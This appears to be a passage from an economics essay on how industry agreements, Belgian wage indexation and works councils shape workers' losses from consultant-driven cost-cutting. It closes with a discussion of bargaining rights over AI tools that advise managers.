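An industry agreement sets minimum pay and conditions for many employers at once. It can limit cost-cutting advice in a way a single firm's union cannot, because a firm that follows the agreement doesn't have to worry about rivals that pay less. It also reduces the savings from outsourcing if the contractor has to pay the same rates. But in Germany, employers can choose whether to join such an agreement. Agreements covered about 52% of German workers in 2020, although only 15% belonged to a union.

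Jäger and Schoefer describe a study of 18 rich countries that they did with Suresh Naidu. The share of workers covered by collective bargaining ranges from about 12% in the United States to nearly 100% in France. Countries with higher coverage have much less wage inequality, but the pay gap between covered and uncovered workers within each country is too small to fully explain the difference in inequality.

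One possible reason is that agreements also raise pay at firms they don't cover. Suppose cleaners would earn $15 an hour without an agreement. The agreement sets $18 at covered firms, and other firms raise their pay to $17 to keep their staff. The gap between the two groups is only $1, but the agreement has raised pay by $3 at covered firms and $2 at the others. Countries with high coverage also differ in their taxes, schools and politics, so bargaining may not be the whole explanation.

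High bargaining coverage didn't stop business managers in Denmark from holding down pay, because most agreements left actual pay to negotiations within the firm. An industry minimum of $18 an hour doesn't protect a worker earning $30 whose new chief executive stops giving raises. The workers with the largest rents to lose are often those paid furthest above the minimum.

### Belgium's indexed wages

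Belgium ties wages to prices. PropertyWeb explains that wages go up when the government's "health index" of consumer prices, which leaves out alcohol, tobacco and fuel, passes a set threshold. The timing varies by industry, and many workers get one adjustment a year. *Wage differentiation in belgium* describes the rest of the system as highly centralized, with close regulation of bargaining, including limits on raises beyond indexation, so that indexation doesn't make Belgian firms uncompetitive.

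A Belgian employer therefore has less room than an American one to hold down pay quietly. Suppose prices rise by 2% a year and similar firms raise pay by 2.5%. If an employer gives only the 2% that indexation requires, its pay will be 2.4% behind after five years, and about 1.5% behind on average over the period. Without indexation, the employer could give no raises, and its pay would be nearly 12% behind after five years, and about 7% behind on average.

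Indexation could explain why consultants in Belgium did not bring large pay cuts, but not why pay rose by 2.7%, because the comparison firms had to index wages too. The limit on raises makes a gain of that size more surprising. It also gives some support to the idea that clients changed their mix of workers, since the limit doesn't control whom a firm hires.

Indexation also doesn't completely rule out rent shifting. The Belgian study's pay estimate has a standard error of 0.6 percentage points, so the study would probably have detected an average fall of 1.5%. Workers were also receiving a share of rents that firms could take back. Goos and Konings (2000), in *Does Rent-Sharing Exist in Belgium?*, found that firms with 10% more profit per worker eventually paid about 1% more, and that differences in profit could account for a spread in pay of about 60% of the average wage.

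Some of those rents come from bargaining at individual firms, on top of the industry agreement. *Productivity and wage effects of firm‑level collective agreements* found that firm agreements in Belgium raised both productivity and pay, but raised pay by more than productivity only in industries where a few firms dominate. Firms with agreements in those industries would gain the most from advice to cut labor costs. Indexation protects their workers' existing wages better than it protects raises.

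Wage rules can also shift workers' losses from pay to jobs. If a consultant recommends cutting the payroll by 5% and the firm can't reduce wages, it can cut jobs instead. The small drop in employment at Belgian clients fits this explanation, though it could be due to chance.

Indexation hasn't kept labor's share from falling in Belgium as a whole. In *Level and development of the wage share in Belgium*, Basselier, Jonckheere and Langenus (2025) found that the share had fallen since 2013, while the euro area's had been more stable. The main reason was that productivity grew faster than real hourly pay, according to The Brussels Times' *Belgian wage share declines; inequality also decreases*. A wage freeze in 2015 and cuts in employers' social security contributions also lowered the share. Those contributions count as part of workers' pay, so cutting them reduces labor's share even if take-home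 pay doesn't fall.

This is what one would expect from a rule that ties pay to prices. If productivity grows by 1% a year and pay only keeps up with inflation, a labor share of 60% falls to 54.3% after ten years. FGTB (2025), a Belgian union federation, credits indexation with protecting purchasing power during the energy crisis but complains that workers are not paid for their rising productivity.

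### How to test the Belgian explanation

The most direct test would be to repeat the consulting study in a country with looser wage rules. If the same consultancies worked for similar firms in both countries, and pay fell only in the country without indexation, Belgium's rules would be a likely reason pay did not fall there. This result would not be conclusive, since firms in the two countries might hire consultants for different purposes.

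Germany would allow a better comparison because some of its firms have industry agreements and others in the same industry don't. A researcher could estimate the effect of consulting on pay in each group and subtract one from the other:

protection = effect on pay with an agreement − effect on pay without one

If consulting raised pay by 1% at firms covered by a collective agreement and lowered it by 2% at other firms, the difference would be three percentage points. German social security records follow individual workers, so the comparison could also separate raises from changes in the workforce. It would still need a record of which firms hired consultants, like the one Belgian tax invoices provide. Firms also choose whether to join an agreement, and those that stay out may already be keener to cut costs.

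The 2015 indexation freeze offers a test within Belgium. If indexation had been holding up pay at consultants' clients, pay at those clients should have fallen relative to pay at similar firms during the freeze. But the Belgian study has only about 21 consulting events a year. With two years of events, the standard error for pay would grow from 0.6 to about 1.6 percentage points, so only a change of more than three points would be distinguishable from noise.

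### Which institutions reduced workers' losses

An institution's effect on average pay does not show whether it protects workers from cost-cutting, because it can raise the average without protecting anyone or protect some workers without changing the average. Evidence of protection has to come from cases where workers were losing jobs or pay.

| Institution | Losses studied | Result |
|---|---|---|
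| Worker voice in Finland | Job losses in a recession | Fewer involuntary losses |
| Mexico's ban on outsourcing core work | Pay lost through staffing firms | Pay and labor's share rose |
| Collective agreements in Germany | Pay of remaining workers after outsourcing | Higher pay only at firms with an agreement |
| A third of board seats in Germany | None | No clear change in average pay or labor's share |
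| Belgian indexation | None | Pay did not fall after consulting, for unknown reasons |

The evidence from Finland and Mexico is the strongest, because a change in the law determined which firms had to act. The German result on outsourcing is weaker, since firms with agreements differ from firms without them. It also covers only the workers who stayed.

Works councils and most industry agreements plausibly protect workers, but this has not been established. The same is true of the Watertown ban and the Bedaux strikes, which changed what managers could do, at least for a time. We don't know what workers would have earned without them.

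None of the institutions in the table was tested against a business-trained chief executive who gives smaller raises every year. Finnish representatives had no say over wages, and the Mexican law dealt with one way of avoiding them. Both helped more against sudden losses than they would against gradual ones.

### Bargaining over AI

German works councils already have some power over AI that advises managers. Their rights over monitoring and working hours cover software that scores employees' calls or assigns their shifts. Since 2021, German law has also entitled a council to an outside expert when it has to assess an AI system. If a company uses AI to draw up rules for choosing whom to hire, transfer or dismiss, the council's rights over such rules still apply.

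A works council's rights over software depend on what the software does. An executive who asks a language model whether to close a plant hasn't necessarily introduced a system for monitoring employees. The council would become involved when the company planned the closure, as it would if McKinsey had suggested it. By then, managers may have made up their minds. A council with its own expert could at least ask what data the recommendation was based on and whether the software had evaluated any alternative to layoffs.

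The European Union's AI Act requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work, but it does not give them a right to refuse the system.

American unions have to win such terms in their contracts. Under the Writers Guild of America's 2023 agreement with film and television studios, studios could not require writers to use AI and had to disclose any AI-generated material they gave writers. These clauses deal with AI that does the work. The agreement also set a minimum number of writers for many television series, which may be more useful against AI that gives advice, because a studio could not go below that number even if its software recommended doing so.

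Negotiators can write similar limits without mentioning AI. A minimum number of nurses per ward, a guaranteed number of weekly hours or a formula that ties raises to value added would apply whether cost-cutting advice came from a consultant, a chief executive or an AI system. A rule that covered only AI would leave managers free to make the same cuts without using AI.

The studies of board seats and worker voice use data from before language models were in common use, so they can't show whether rights over AI protect pay. A useful study would follow workers at call centers that bought the same staffing software, including centers with and without a works council. It would need data on hours and earnings as well as hourly wages, because French cleaners lost most of their income through shorter hours.
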